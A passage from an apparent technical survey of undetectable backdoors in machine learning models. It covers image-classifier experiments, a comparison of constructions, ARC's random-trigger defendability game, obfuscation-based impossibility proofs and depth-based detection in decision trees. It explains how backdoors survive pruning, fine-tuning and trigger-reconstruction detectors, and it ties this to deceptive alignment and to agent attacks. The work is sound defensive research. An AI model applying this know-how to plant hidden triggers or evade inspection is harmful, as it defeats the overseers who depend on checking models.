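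In May 2026, two groups extended the sparse PCA approach to more common networks without obfuscation. Both tested the Vision Transformer (ViT), which applies the transformer architecture to images, and ResNet-18, a widely used older type of network. Neither tested a language model.

Choudhary and colleagues, who hide their backdoor under random noise, also tested a small convolutional network. On SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (images of traffic signs), triggers succeeded 61% to 96% of the time on average, depending on the network. The ViT lost less than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on every image set, but ResNet-18 lost 9.1 points on SVHN.

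The noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so a loss of 9 points could often reveal the backdoor. The theorem guarantees only that the advantage of every efficient test shrinks toward zero as the layers get wider. It doesn't give a rate, so it doesn't rule out detection in a network of fixed size. The ViT result on CIFAR-10 is more convincing, since accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

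Choudhary and colleagues measured each detector's advantage, the gap between the share of backdoored models it flagged and the share of clean ones. Averaged over nine combinations of network and image set, three detectors that try to reconstruct triggers had advantages of 0.14 (Neural Cleanse), 0.01 (FeatureRE) and 0.21 (UNICORN). UNICORN reached 0.5 in two combinations. FeatureRE flagged either every model or none in eight of the nine, so its failure is weak evidence that this backdoor is especially well hidden.

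They then trained the suspect models for 20 more passes through a few hundred clean images. On CIFAR-10, triggers still worked more than 99% of the time in the small network and the ViT. In ResNet-18 on SVHN, the triggers' success rate fell from 80% to 3%. Accuracy on ordinary images often recovered after a single pass even when the backdoor survived, so a defender could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

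Eggen and colleagues object to the comparison behind the theorem because a trained network with added noise is not a naturally occurring clean model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, since a sound detector must accept any model that behaves cleanly. Their argument holds for a defender who wants to avoid rejecting harmless models. But if the IRS could recognize the noise, it could refuse every noisy model and lose little, just as it could with obfuscated models.

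The theorem also requires the noisy model to behave like the original. Choudhary and colleagues prove this only for inputs on which the original scores one answer clearly above the others. In their tests, the two models agreed on 97.2% to nearly 100% of images.

Eggen and colleagues do without masking noise by using a direction that training has already created. A network that separates deer from horses must represent the difference internally, and their backdoor strengthens the network's response along that direction. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples). Each backdoor was meant to make the network mistake one chosen class for another.

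Across 16 combinations of network and class pair, triggers succeeded 85% to 100% of the time. But the same triggers also worked on clean networks 0% to 96% of the time, so the backdoor's contribution varied widely. It raised the success rate from 0% to 89% in one blood-cell test on the ViT, but only from 91% to 95% in a test where triggers made networks classify cars as trucks. Accuracy fell by up to 9 points in ResNet-18 and 3 points in the ViT.

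Eggen and colleagues tried several defenses that change the weights, stopping each before accuracy dropped by more than 5%.

| Defense | Trigger success afterward |
|---|---|
| Pruning (removing weights that seem unimportant) | 44% to 100% |
| Clipping unusually large weights | 35% to 100% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 55% to 100% |

Neural Cleanse failed to identify the target class reliably in any of the 16 combinations. SmoothInv, another method for reconstructing triggers, did not neutralize the backdoor, and neither did five passes of further training, with or without pruning. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that enough further training would remove it, since that amounts to retraining the model.

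They have no proof that their backdoor is undetectable. A proof would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that ordinary training produces, which nobody has. They conjecture that no practical test can detect the backdoor if the customer has no clean model to compare against and cannot train one. They also concede that an inspector could estimate the direction they use, because it is not random. An outsider with pictures of both classes might therefore be able to construct a trigger, so this backdoor is not guaranteed to be unelicitable.

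### How the constructions compare

The 2022 backdoor is now easy to implement. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with two standard Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models in the weights or the answers, but the case for undetectability still depends on the lattice assumption.

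In the table, "access" means what the inspector can see.

| Construction | Architecture | Assumption | Access | Guarantee | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues: signatures | Any classifier | One-way functions | Black-box | Undetectable and non-replicable | Needs only standard signatures |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues: random Fourier features | One hidden layer | Hard lattice problems | White-box | Undetectable, but easy to copy | Collins and colleagues built it with ordinary software |
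| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues: sparse PCA | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Planted clique conjecture | White-box | Undetectable, but easy to copy | Too simple for most modern tasks |
| Kalavasis and colleagues: classifiers | Any network, after obfuscation | iO and one-way functions | White-box | Undetectable and non-replicable | Purely theoretical |
| Kalavasis and colleagues: language models | Any language model, after obfuscation | The same, plus a way to hide bits in text | White-box | Undetectable | Purely theoretical |
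| Draguns and colleagues | Transformer language models | Cryptographic hardness | White-box | Unelicitable, but not undetectable | Requires direct control of the weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random compressing layer and limits on later layers | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the key's value | White-box | Statistically close to honest models | Small demonstration on clothing images |
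| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers, including ResNet-18 and ViT | Hardness of sparse PCA | White-box | Undetectable among clean models with similar noise, as layers grow wider | Works on three image sets, sometimes with a large loss of accuracy |
| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet-18 and ViT | Conjecture about trained weights | White-box, with no clean model for comparison | No proof; survived the defenses tried | Works on four image sets, with uneven benefit over ordinary adversarial examples |

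## When can a trigger be caught, and why does it matter who chooses it?

A defender may be able to recognize a trigger when one arrives, even if an inspector cannot tell that the model is backdoored. Christiano and colleagues worked out when a defender with unlimited computing power can do this. Their answer is exact up to a constant factor, but it holds only if the trigger is chosen at random.

### The random-trigger game

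The game concerns a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as all networks with a given architecture. The defender commits to a detection method, which the attacker knows. The moves are then:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and a clean model f from F.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored model f* from F.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with x*.
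5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The backdoored model is ε-valid if it disagrees with f on x* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D, as in the earlier definition of a backdoor.

The defender wins if it accepts the clean pair, if it rejects the backdoored one, or if the attacker's model is not ε-valid. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

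The defender has white-box access to the suspect model and can see its answers on as many random inputs from D as it likes. These answers are the only labels the defender gets, so if the model is backdoored, the defender isn't told what the clean model would have answered.

In the tax example, Eve first designs an honest model. A random taxpayer then asks her for help, and she alters the model to give the wrong answer on that person's filing and very few others. The IRS receives a model and a filing and must decide whether Eve altered the model for that filing.

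Both f and f* must come from F. If F contained every possible function, Eve could flip a single answer and leave no pattern for the IRS to notice. In a restricted class, changing one answer may force her to change others, and those changes count toward the limit ε.

### What happens if the attacker chooses

If Eve could choose the trigger herself, she could take any two models that agree on almost every filing and use a filing on which they disagree as the trigger. Either model could serve as the clean one, so the IRS would have no basis for rejecting one and accepting the other. ARC concludes that in general the defender could do no better than chance.

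Choosing the trigger at random does not help if Eve sees it before she chooses the clean model. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class of functions that each flag exactly one of 2ⁿ equally likely filings and pass the rest. When Eve sees the trigger x*, she chooses the function that flags x* as the clean model and delivers a backdoored model that flags a different filing, picked at random. The two models disagree on only two filings, or about two in a million if n is 20.

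If the IRS receives the clean model, it sees a function that flags one random filing, together with an unrelated random filing. It sees the same thing if it receives the backdoored model and the trigger. With a small adjustment for coincidences, the two cases have exactly the same distribution, so every detection method wins at most half the time. Eve succeeds by starting with a model that already treats x* specially and removing the special treatment.

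This class is about as simple as a class can be. Its VC dimension is 1, because it contains functions that flag or pass any single filing but none that flags two. A simple class therefore can't protect a defender when the order of moves favors the attacker.

The proper order of moves reverses the result. Eve must now commit to a clean model that flags one filing, a, before the trigger x* is drawn at random. The trigger is almost certainly a different filing, which the clean model passes, so her backdoored model has to flag it. The only function in the class that flags x* flags no other filing. The IRS can therefore reject the filing it receives whenever the model flags it. A clean model would flag a random filing with probability only 1/2ⁿ, so the IRS almost always wins this way.

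### How rare the disagreements must be

For a class with VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence any defender can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)).

The symbol Θ means that the true value lies between two constant multiples of dε. The full proof shows that the attacker can limit any defender's probability of winning to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or 1/2, whichever is larger. The defender can always achieve at least 1 − 15dε, and can get 1/2 by guessing. To be nearly certain of winning, a defender needs ε to be much smaller than 1/d.

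This threshold comes from learning theory. A learner needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d. If ε is much smaller than 1/d, a sample of that size probably contains no input on which the clean and backdoored models disagree. The defender can then learn from the suspect model's answers almost as if they came from the clean model.

In the proof of the limit on defenders, Eve uses a set of d inputs that F can label in all 2ᵈ ways. She makes one of these inputs very common and gives each of the others probability ε. Her clean model outputs 0 on the common input and random values on the rare ones. If the trigger is a rare input, she flips only the output on that input. F contains the resulting function because it contains every labeling of the set, and the function's disagreement rate with the clean model is exactly ε.

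A random list of answers with one entry flipped is still a random list. So when the IRS receives a rare input, it can't tell whether Eve has flipped the answer, and it loses half the time. When the trigger is the common input, Eve can't change the answer without exceeding ε, so the IRS wins. With d = 100 and ε = 1/1,000, the IRS receives a rare input in 9.9% of games, so no defender can win more than about 95% of the time.

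### Learning from small samples and taking a vote

The defender predicts what the clean model would have answered on the input it received, and rejects if the suspect model answers differently. To do this, the defender collects random inputs with the suspect model's answers and applies a learning method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. Given m − 1 correctly labeled examples, this method predicts the label of one new random input with an error rate of at most d/m.

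A small sample may not contain enough information to learn from, but a large one is more likely to include an input on which the backdoored model gives a wrong answer, which could mislead the learner. Christiano and colleagues set m just above 1/(5ε), so that each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including a wrong answer. This risk is still high, so the defender repeats the procedure r times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

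Voting almost eliminates the danger from wrong answers in the samples. Because the samples are independent, the share of spoiled ones is very unlikely to rise far above one fifth, and the probability that it reaches one quarter is at most e^(−r/200).

Voting helps much less if the input is hard to predict, because all the votes are on the same input and most may be wrong together. But the learner's average error rate is at most d/m, so the probability that a quarter or more of the votes fail for this reason is at most 4d/m. If fewer than a quarter of the votes fail for each reason, the majority is right. For a clean model, the samples contain no wrong answers, and the probability of losing is at most 2d/m. Averaging the two cases gives a total failure probability of at most 3d/m + e^(−r/200)/2.

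The proof needs a random trigger for its bound on hard inputs. The learner's error rate is an average over random inputs, and some inputs may be much harder than others. Since Eve fixed the clean model before x* was drawn at random, the learner is no more likely to err on the trigger than on any other random input. If Eve could choose the trigger, she could look for an input on which the learner usually fails.

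Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the models disagree on one input in a million. Each sample then contains about 200,000 inputs. The term 3d/m is 0.15%, and with 2,000 votes the other term adds about 0.002 percentage points. The defender therefore loses at most about 0.15% of games, but it has to collect 400 million answers from the suspect model.

If the models disagree on one input in a thousand, the samples shrink to about 200 inputs and the bound on the failure probability, 3d/m, is about 1.5. A bound above 1 is uninformative. The best possible confidence at this rate is between 50% and 95%, the upper limit set by Eve's strategy. For a class of this size, the voting method guarantees better than even odds only if ε is below 1/3,000.

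The guarantee is much harder to meet for neural networks, whose VC dimension is similar to their number of parameters. If a network's VC dimension were one million, ε would have to be below one in 30 million. ARC points out that VC bounds for neural networks are notoriously weak, and that the defense would benefit if learning worked better in practice than the theory predicts. This is plausible because the defense is itself a form of learning, but the benefit would have to be tested rather than proved. ARC calls the method "distillation plus ensembling", and how well distillation removes backdoors from real networks is a separate question. The 1994 learning method also takes exponential time, so a defender limited to polynomial time would need a different one.

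### The origin of the vote in data poisoning

Christiano and colleagues adapted the voting argument from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022). In that paper, an adversary tampers with the training data instead of the model. The adversary sees the training set and one random test input, then replaces up to a share η of the training examples to cause an error on that input. For example, a loan applicant might corrupt a bank's records to get one application approved.

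Hanneke and colleagues divide the n training examples into about 7ηn parts, train a separate predictor on each and take a majority vote. The adversary can replace at most ηn examples, so it can corrupt only about one seventh of the parts. With ten million examples and 100 replacements, there would be about 700 parts of about 14,000 examples each. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the error rate is at most 42ηd, which is 4.2% in this example if d is 100, and that no learner can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor.

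A defender in the random-trigger game has an advantage over this learner because the defender can use the suspect model to label new inputs. It can therefore draw a fresh sample for each vote instead of dividing a fixed dataset.

Both results assume that some function in the class gives every correct answer. Poisoning does more harm when the labels are noisy. Hanneke and colleagues show that an adversary can then force any deterministic learner to make at least about twice as many errors as the best function in the class. For example, suppose a learner predicts the next toss of a biased coin from a record of past tosses. As the share of heads in the record grows, a deterministic learner has to switch from predicting tails to predicting heads at some point. If the record is near that point, an adversary who knows the next toss can change a few entries to make the learner predict the wrong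 side.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, show that a randomized learner avoids this sudden switch. Its error rate exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most about √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better in general. For d = 100 and η = one in a million, √(dη) is 1%, while dη is only 0.01%. These figures leave out constants and concern poisoned data, so they don't bound the error in the random-trigger game, but they suggest that the game's guarantees could become much weaker if the clean model only approximately belonged to the class.

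### Sampling models near the suspect

The randomized learner of Chornomaz and colleagues picks a function at random from a Boltzmann distribution, in which a function's probability falls exponentially as its error on the training data grows. Christiano and colleagues had already analyzed a backdoor defense based on a similar idea.

The defender starts with a prior distribution P, which assigns a probability to every function in F before the game begins. Writing f′ for the suspect model and |h − f′| for the share of ordinary inputs on which h and f′ disagree, the defender draws a function h with probability proportional to

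P(h) · e^(−m|h − f′|).

It then accepts if h and f′ agree on the input it has received, and rejects otherwise. The larger m is, the closer the draw is likely to be to the suspect model. If m is one million, a function that disagrees with f′ on one input in a million keeps about 37% of its prior weight, while one that disagrees on ten in a million keeps 0.005%.

A larger m makes h a more accurate copy of the suspect model, but also more likely to copy the backdoor. Replacing f with f* changes every disagreement rate by at most ε, so it changes the probability of drawing any given function by a factor of at most e^(2mε). Christiano and colleagues set m to 1/ε, which makes this bound about 7.4. So if functions drawn around the clean model rarely give a wrong answer on x*, the same is true of functions drawn around the backdoored model.

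This part of the argument works for every input, including one Eve chose. The remaining step depends on the trigger being random. It shows that draws around the clean model are right on most ordinary inputs, with an average error rate of at most a constant times (d/m)·log(m/d). The defense therefore fails with probability at most a constant times dε·log(1/(dε)). For d = 100 and ε = one in a million, the logarithm is about 9, so ignoring constants, this bound is roughly nine times as large as the one for voting.

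The extra factor arises because the distribution always leaves some weight on functions that differ from the suspect model. The distribution behaves somewhat like a learner who has seen m examples with noisy labels. Christiano and colleagues construct classes for which the draws are this inaccurate, so removing the factor would require a different proof.

The guarantee also depends on the prior. The defender can sample from a prior that works for every clean model by drawing m random inputs, choosing at random among all the ways F can label them, and returning a function that fits the chosen labels. With a different prior, the defender can still test whether the method suits the model it received by measuring how often the sampled functions disagree with that model.

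Christiano and colleagues consider this defense more promising for real backdoors, although their bound for it is weaker. It needs only one draw, whereas voting requires the defender to learn the function many times. The defender might also approximate the draw by making small random changes to the suspect model's parameters, without training anything from scratch. They have not shown that this approximation keeps the guarantee.

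### Who chooses what, and which threats fit

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let Eve choose the filing to attack. They avoid the symmetry problem because nature chooses the correct labels and their defender doesn't have to recover the answer of one particular clean model. In the example where each function flags a single filing, the IRS could ignore Eve's model and pass everything. It would be wrong about one filing in 2ⁿ, but Eve would have no influence over its answers. Their definition counts this outcome as safe.

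*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting in which the defender trains the model and the attacker then sends it a batch of inputs. The attacker can choose any inputs but succeeds only if the model gets many of them wrong and the defender fails to notice that the batch is unusual. In a related protocol for watermarks, which are hidden behaviors that let an owner recognize a model, the party sending the inputs also supplies the model. If the VC dimension d is bounded, a defense exists against attackers with unlimited computing power, and the defender's computation grows only polynomially with d/ε, where ε is now the model's permitted error rate.

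| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | Głuch and colleagues (defense protocol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the ordinary inputs? | The attacker | Nature | Nature |
| Who chooses the correct answers? | The attacker, by choosing the clean model | Nature | Nature |
| Who supplies the model? | The attacker | The attacker | The defender |
| Who chooses the input to attack? | Chance | The attacker | The attacker |
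| What limits the attacker? | The trigger is random, and the models may rarely disagree | The correct answers follow a known kind of pattern, and the model must be accurate | The inputs must look natural |
| Which threat fits best? | Somebody alters a finished model to change its answer on one ordinary case | A vendor sells a model and then exploits it | An outsider sends hostile inputs to a model |

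Głuch and colleagues note that their definitions are not directly comparable to those of Christiano and colleagues. An attacker who controls the distribution is harder to stop, but one who can't choose the trigger is easier to stop. A proof that a defense works in one setting therefore doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

The random-trigger game best fits an insider with one chance to alter a model that someone else designed. Suppose an employee changes a bank's finished model to approve a friend's loan. If the friend is an ordinary applicant whom the designers did not have in mind, a random draw reasonably describes the trigger. The game also gives the attacker more power than many real attackers have. Kaneko observes that someone who can only poison the training data cannot choose the backdoored function directly.

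The game doesn't fit Eve's tax evasion service well. Her customers alter their filings until the model passes them, so their triggers are not random draws from the ordinary filings. Triggers for the digital signature backdoor aren't random draws either, because a random filing almost never contains a valid signature. The voting defense might still catch some of these triggers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The framework of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues covers such chosen filings, provided Eve can't influence which filings are typical or which count as fraudulent.

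Attacks on AI agents through web pages and documents resemble the setting of Głuch and colleagues, since the attacker writes the input but does not touch the model. Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss (*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, 2025) cite these attacks as a reason to study whether a model can recognize hostile inputs. In their version of the protocol, the defender can succeed by flagging the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones. The protocol is not meant to cover attackers who don't care whether their inputs look natural, since the defender could learn to filter those inputs out.

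ARC suggests other ways to break the symmetry between clean and backdoored models. The attacker might choose the trigger, but only from inputs that satisfy a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. The rules might instead limit the attacker's computing power or require the clean model to be learned from a dataset. ARC is interested in these variants partly because, in deceptive alignment, the model's own reasoning, rather than chance, would determine the triggers.

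## What can a defender with limited computing power detect?

The voting defense catches random triggers if the disagreement rate is low enough, but the learning method behind it takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also analyze the random-trigger game with a defender who must finish in polynomial time. Such a defender can protect every class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn, and some classes that no efficient algorithm can learn. However, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the defender cannot protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

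### What efficient defendability requires

Let n be the number of bits in an input and δ the failure probability the defender will tolerate. A class of functions is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that a defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ). The defender's running time must be polynomial in n and 1/δ.

The definition has to limit ε because even a defender with unlimited computing power needs ε to be much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. If d is 1,000, the defender needs ε to be at most about 1 in 50,000 to win 99% of games.

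With unlimited time, a polynomially small ε is always enough. Christiano and colleagues consider only classes whose functions have descriptions of polynomial length. If each description has R bits, the class contains at most 2ᴿ functions. Labeling d inputs in every possible way takes 2ᵈ functions, so d is at most R, and the voting defense works once ε is well below δ/R. So when a class fails the definition, it is because the defender lacks computing time, not information.

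### Every efficient learner gives a defense

The user of a PAC learner sets a maximum error rate and a maximum probability of exceeding it. An efficient PAC learner runs in time polynomial in n and the reciprocals of these two numbers. It must meet both limits for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs.

Christiano and colleagues replace the 1994 method in the voting defense with such a learner. They set both numbers to δ/12, so a prediction for one new random input is wrong with probability at most δ/6. The defender trains about 200·ln(1/δ) predictors on separate samples and takes a majority vote as before. For δ = 1%, each predictor may err on one input in 1,200, and 922 votes are enough. The defender then loses at most 0.5% of games because of inputs that are hard to predict, and less than another 0.5% because of samples that contain a wrong answer.

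If the learner needs M examples for each vote, ε must be below about 1/(5M) so that most samples contain no wrong answers. An efficient learner has time to read only polynomially many examples, so a polynomially small ε is enough.

### Classes that are easier to defend than to learn

The converse is false, at least in an idealized setting called the random oracle model. A random oracle is an imaginary table that every program can read. It lists an independent coin toss for every string of bits. Christiano and colleagues use it to define 2ⁿ functions, one for each n-bit key K. On input x, the function with key K returns the table's entry for K followed by x.

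Any two of these functions almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs. Eve commits to one of them as the clean model and then needs another that almost always agrees with it, but none does. A defender who accepts everything therefore wins. Choosing an unusual input distribution doesn't help Eve. An input with probability above ε cannot be the trigger, because changing the answer on it alone would exceed the limit on disagreement. She has to spread enough probability over rarer inputs, where the functions still disagree about half the time.

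These functions can't feasibly be learned because their answers follow no pattern. If n is 20, a learner that takes 1.5²⁰ steps, or about 3,300, can write at most about 2^3,300 different programs. A program chosen without reference to the table has a chance of at most e^(−131,072) of matching a given function on three quarters of the inputs, so almost certainly none of the programs the learner could write does. A program that looked up answers in the table with the right key would match perfectly, but a learner could find that key only by trying keys, and the number of keys grows exponentially with n.

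Christiano and colleagues call the counterexample unsatisfying because detection is trivial when the attacker has no valid move. They fix this with a class of special-cased functions, each consisting of a function from the first class, one exceptional input and the answer to give on that input. The attacker can always plant a backdoor by making the trigger the exceptional input. Under the uniform distribution, the backdoored model differs from the clean one with probability at most 2/2ⁿ, because their answers can differ only on the trigger and on the clean model's own exceptional input.

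The defender reads the exceptional input from the model's description and rejects the model if it matches the input the defender received. A random input matches a clean model's exception with probability only 1/2ⁿ, so the defender almost always wins. The functions remain impossible to learn efficiently, because one exception barely changes them. This shows that a defender can catch backdoors in a class it cannot learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues find the example somewhat contrived. Every model in the class records its exception in a labeled slot, which a real attacker would have no reason to provide.

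Both classes also depend on the imaginary table. A real table of coin tosses for 100-bit inputs and keys would need 2²⁰⁰ entries, too many for any efficient program to contain. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function can replace the table. If it can, the existence of one-way functions would be enough to give a class that efficient programs can evaluate and defend but not learn.

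Their proof does not apply directly because two keys of a pseudorandom function may give almost the same function. For example, a designer could extend the key to specify one input on which the function flips its output. An observer without the key would almost never encounter that input, so the function would still look random. But if two keys differed only in the input they specified, their functions would disagree on just two inputs. Christiano and colleagues suggest that adapting the proof might not be too difficult.

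### Why nobody can efficiently defend all circuits

An attacker can try to hide a backdoor by obfuscating the model. Indistinguishability obfuscation alone does not guarantee that this works, because it only hides which of two equivalent programs was obfuscated, and a backdoored model must differ from a clean one on the trigger. Christiano and colleagues solve this problem by combining obfuscation with a puncturable pseudorandom function.

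For any input x*, the owner of such a function can turn the secret key K into a punctured key that gives the right answer on every other input. Someone who holds only the punctured key cannot efficiently tell the function's true answer on x* from a random bit.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali published a suitable function in 1986, long before cryptographers defined puncturing. The key serves as the first seed, which a pseudorandom generator stretches into two new ones. The first bit of the input selects one of the two, the generator stretches that one, the second bit selects again, and so on. After n steps, the function outputs one bit of the last seed.

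To puncture the key at x*, the owner keeps only the n seeds that the path to x* did not select, one from each step. For 20-bit inputs, that is 20 seeds. The path to any other input leaves the path to x* at some step, and the kept seed at that step leads to the right answer. None of the kept seeds leads to x*.

In Eve's attack on circuits, all inputs are equally likely. She picks a random key K, writes a program that computes the pseudorandom function F with that key, and obfuscates it to make the clean model f. After the trigger x* is drawn at random, she punctures K at x* and obfuscates a program that uses the punctured key and stores an exception for x*. This gives the backdoored model f*. The proof also uses an intermediate model f̃, which Eve never delivers. She pads all three programs to the same length before obfuscating them.

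| Model | Key inside the program | Answer on x* | Answer on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, f | The full key | F's answer, computed from the key | F's answer |
| Intermediate, f̃ | The key punctured at x* | F's answer, stored in the program | F's answer |
| Backdoored, f* | The key punctured at x* | The opposite of F's answer, stored in the program | F's answer |

The defender receives either f with a fresh random input x or f* with x*. The proof connects these two cases through a chain of pairs, each computationally indistinguishable from the next:

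(f, x) ≈ (f, x*) ≈ (f̃, x*) ≈ (f*, x*).

The first two pairs have exactly the same distribution. Eve chose f before x* was drawn at random, so x* is independent of f, like any other random input.

The second link depends on obfuscation. The clean and intermediate programs work differently but give the same answer on every input, including x*, so no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart, even when the tester knows x*.

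The third link depends on puncturing. The intermediate and backdoored programs differ only in one stored bit. Suppose an efficient test could tell f̃ from f*. Someone given the punctured key and a bit that is either F's true answer on x* or a coin toss could store the bit in the program, obfuscate the program and run the test. The result would help them tell whether the bit was the true answer, which puncturing rules out. This argument works only because the obfuscator runs in polynomial time.

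Each link adds at most a negligible difference, so the two ends of the chain are also computationally indistinguishable. An efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. Eve has changed one of the 2ⁿ answers, the smallest change possible, so a stricter limit on ε would not help the defender.

A defender who had the secret key could compute F's true answer on the received input and reject the suspect model if it gave a different one. A defender with unlimited time could search for the key, so the result is consistent with the voting theorem. ARC sees the key's usefulness as a sign that knowing how a model was made may help a defender. Adding noise to the input could disrupt the obfuscated backdoors of Kalavasis and colleagues, but it would not help here because F gives apparently unrelated answers on neighboring inputs.

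ARC notes that Boolean circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks, so restricting attention to networks doesn't avoid the problem. However, the theorem concerns the hardest circuits in the class. Eve's clean model, for example, computes a function whose outputs look random, so a tax office would have no use for it. The theorem shows that no efficient defender can protect every circuit, but an efficient defender might still be able to protect the models people use.

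The attack also takes an enormous amount of computation because it uses obfuscation. ARC suggests that an attacker might be able to replace the general obfuscator with a private puncturable pseudorandom function, whose punctured key also hides where the owner punctured it.

### Catching a trigger by its depth in a decision tree

A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and each bit's value determines which bit it checks next. Each path through the tree ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. A tree for screening tax returns might check whether the filer is self-employed and, if so, whether the deductions exceed the income. The size of a tree is its number of leaves.

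Christiano and colleagues give a very fast defense for trees of polynomial size when all inputs are equally likely. The defender follows the received input through the suspect tree and counts the different bits the tree examines along the way. This count is the depth of the leaf the input reaches. For trees with at most s leaves, the defender rejects the input if the leaf is so deep that 2^(−depth) is at most δ/s.

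Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender will tolerate a failure rate of 0.1%. Then δ/s is one in a million, and the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more, because 2⁻²⁰ is slightly below one in a million. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 20 with probability 2⁻²⁰, and any deeper leaf with lower probability. Since there are at most 1,000 leaves, the defender rejects a random input to a clean tree with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or 0.095%.

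To see why a backdoored tree must have a deep leaf at the trigger x*, suppose the clean tree reaches depth a on x* and the backdoored tree reaches depth b. The two leaves hold opposite answers, so the trees also disagree on every input that matches x* on the bits they examine along those two paths. There are at most a + b such bits, so the trees disagree on at least 1/2^(a+b) of all inputs.

The proof assumes that ε is below δ²/s², which is one in a trillion in this example. Since 2³⁹ is less than a trillion, a + b must be at least 40. Eve fixed the clean tree before the trigger was drawn at random, so a is at most 19 in more than 99.9% of games. In those games b is at least 21, and the defender rejects.

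The depth test takes about as long as running the tree once, and it needs no other inputs. Learning is slower. It is unknown whether an efficient algorithm can learn polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples alone. Efficient algorithms exist for learners that can choose their inputs, which a defender can do by running the suspect tree on them. But these algorithms generally need a number of runs at least proportional to n.

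The depth test is faster, but it requires disagreements to be much rarer than the voting defense does. There are fewer than 2^10,000 trees with at most 1,000 leaves and 100 input bits, so their VC dimension is below 10,000. The voting theorem then guarantees 99.9% confidence even if the models disagree on nearly seven inputs in a billion, thousands of times more often than the depth test's guarantee allows. But each vote would need about 30 million inputs.

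The proof also depends on the input bits being independent. Suppose almost all filers give opposite answers to two yes-or-no questions. A tree that flags everyone who answers yes to the first question will almost always agree with a tree that flags everyone who answers no to the second. But the two trees, each of depth 1, disagree about a filer who answers yes to both. This breaks the calculation above, but because such filers are rare, it doesn't prove that the test fails against random triggers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar tests would work for other functions made of constant pieces, perhaps even when the inputs are not uniform.

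### Defenses that look inside the computation

Christiano and colleagues call the depth test a mechanistic defense because it examines how the model computed its answer, whereas the voting defense uses only the answers. Since the defender in the game has white-box access, the impossibility theorem for circuits covers mechanistic defenses too. A mechanistic defense can therefore work only if it exploits some structure that general circuits lack.

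Boolean formulas are a natural next case. They consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, and each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats an analogue of the depth test, in which the defender looks at the bits entering each gate and rejects an input that produces a pattern rarely seen on random inputs.

Read's clean formula outputs 1 when the last two input bits, xₙ₋₁ and xₙ, are both 1. The backdoored formula keeps a running value v, which starts as the first bit, x₁. For each later bit xₖ, up to xₙ₋₁, it replaces v with

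(v OR (xₙ AND xₖ)) AND xₖ,

and its answer is the final value of v.

If xₙ is 1, every step sets v to xₖ, so the final value is xₙ₋₁ and the two formulas agree. If xₙ is 0, v stays at 1 only as long as every bit so far has been 1. In this case the clean formula always outputs 0, while the backdoored one outputs 1 if all the other bits are 1. The formulas therefore disagree on exactly one of the 2ⁿ inputs, n − 1 ones followed by a zero.

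No single gate reveals this trigger. Half of all random inputs have xₙ = 1, which resets v to a fresh random bit at every step. Each gate therefore receives every possible pattern of inputs, including the one it receives on the trigger, with probability at least 1/8.

In this example, a defender who looked at two gates together would detect the trigger. At the last step, the trigger sends 1 and 0 into the OR gate that combines v with (xₙ AND xₖ), and two ones into the AND gate that follows it. Each pattern is common, but they occur together only on the trigger. A more elaborate formula might also hide its trigger from tests of gate pairs.

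Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting the formula before testing it. Multiplying out the brackets gives

(x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ₋₁) OR (xₙ AND xₙ₋₁).

The first bracket is 1 on the trigger, but on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs. If n is 20, that is one in 524,288, so a test of the rewritten formula would flag the trigger immediately. But it is difficult to know how to rewrite formulas in general. Multiplying out works here, but it can make other formulas exponentially longer. For example, an AND of 30 brackets, each an OR of two different variables, turns into more than a billion terms.

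Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that there are few examples of mechanistic defenses. In a related research program, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC seeks to estimate properties of a network's behavior from its weights without running it on samples. An optional part of the program is a tool for judging whether outputs look good "for the right reasons."

### The unsettled case of shallow circuits

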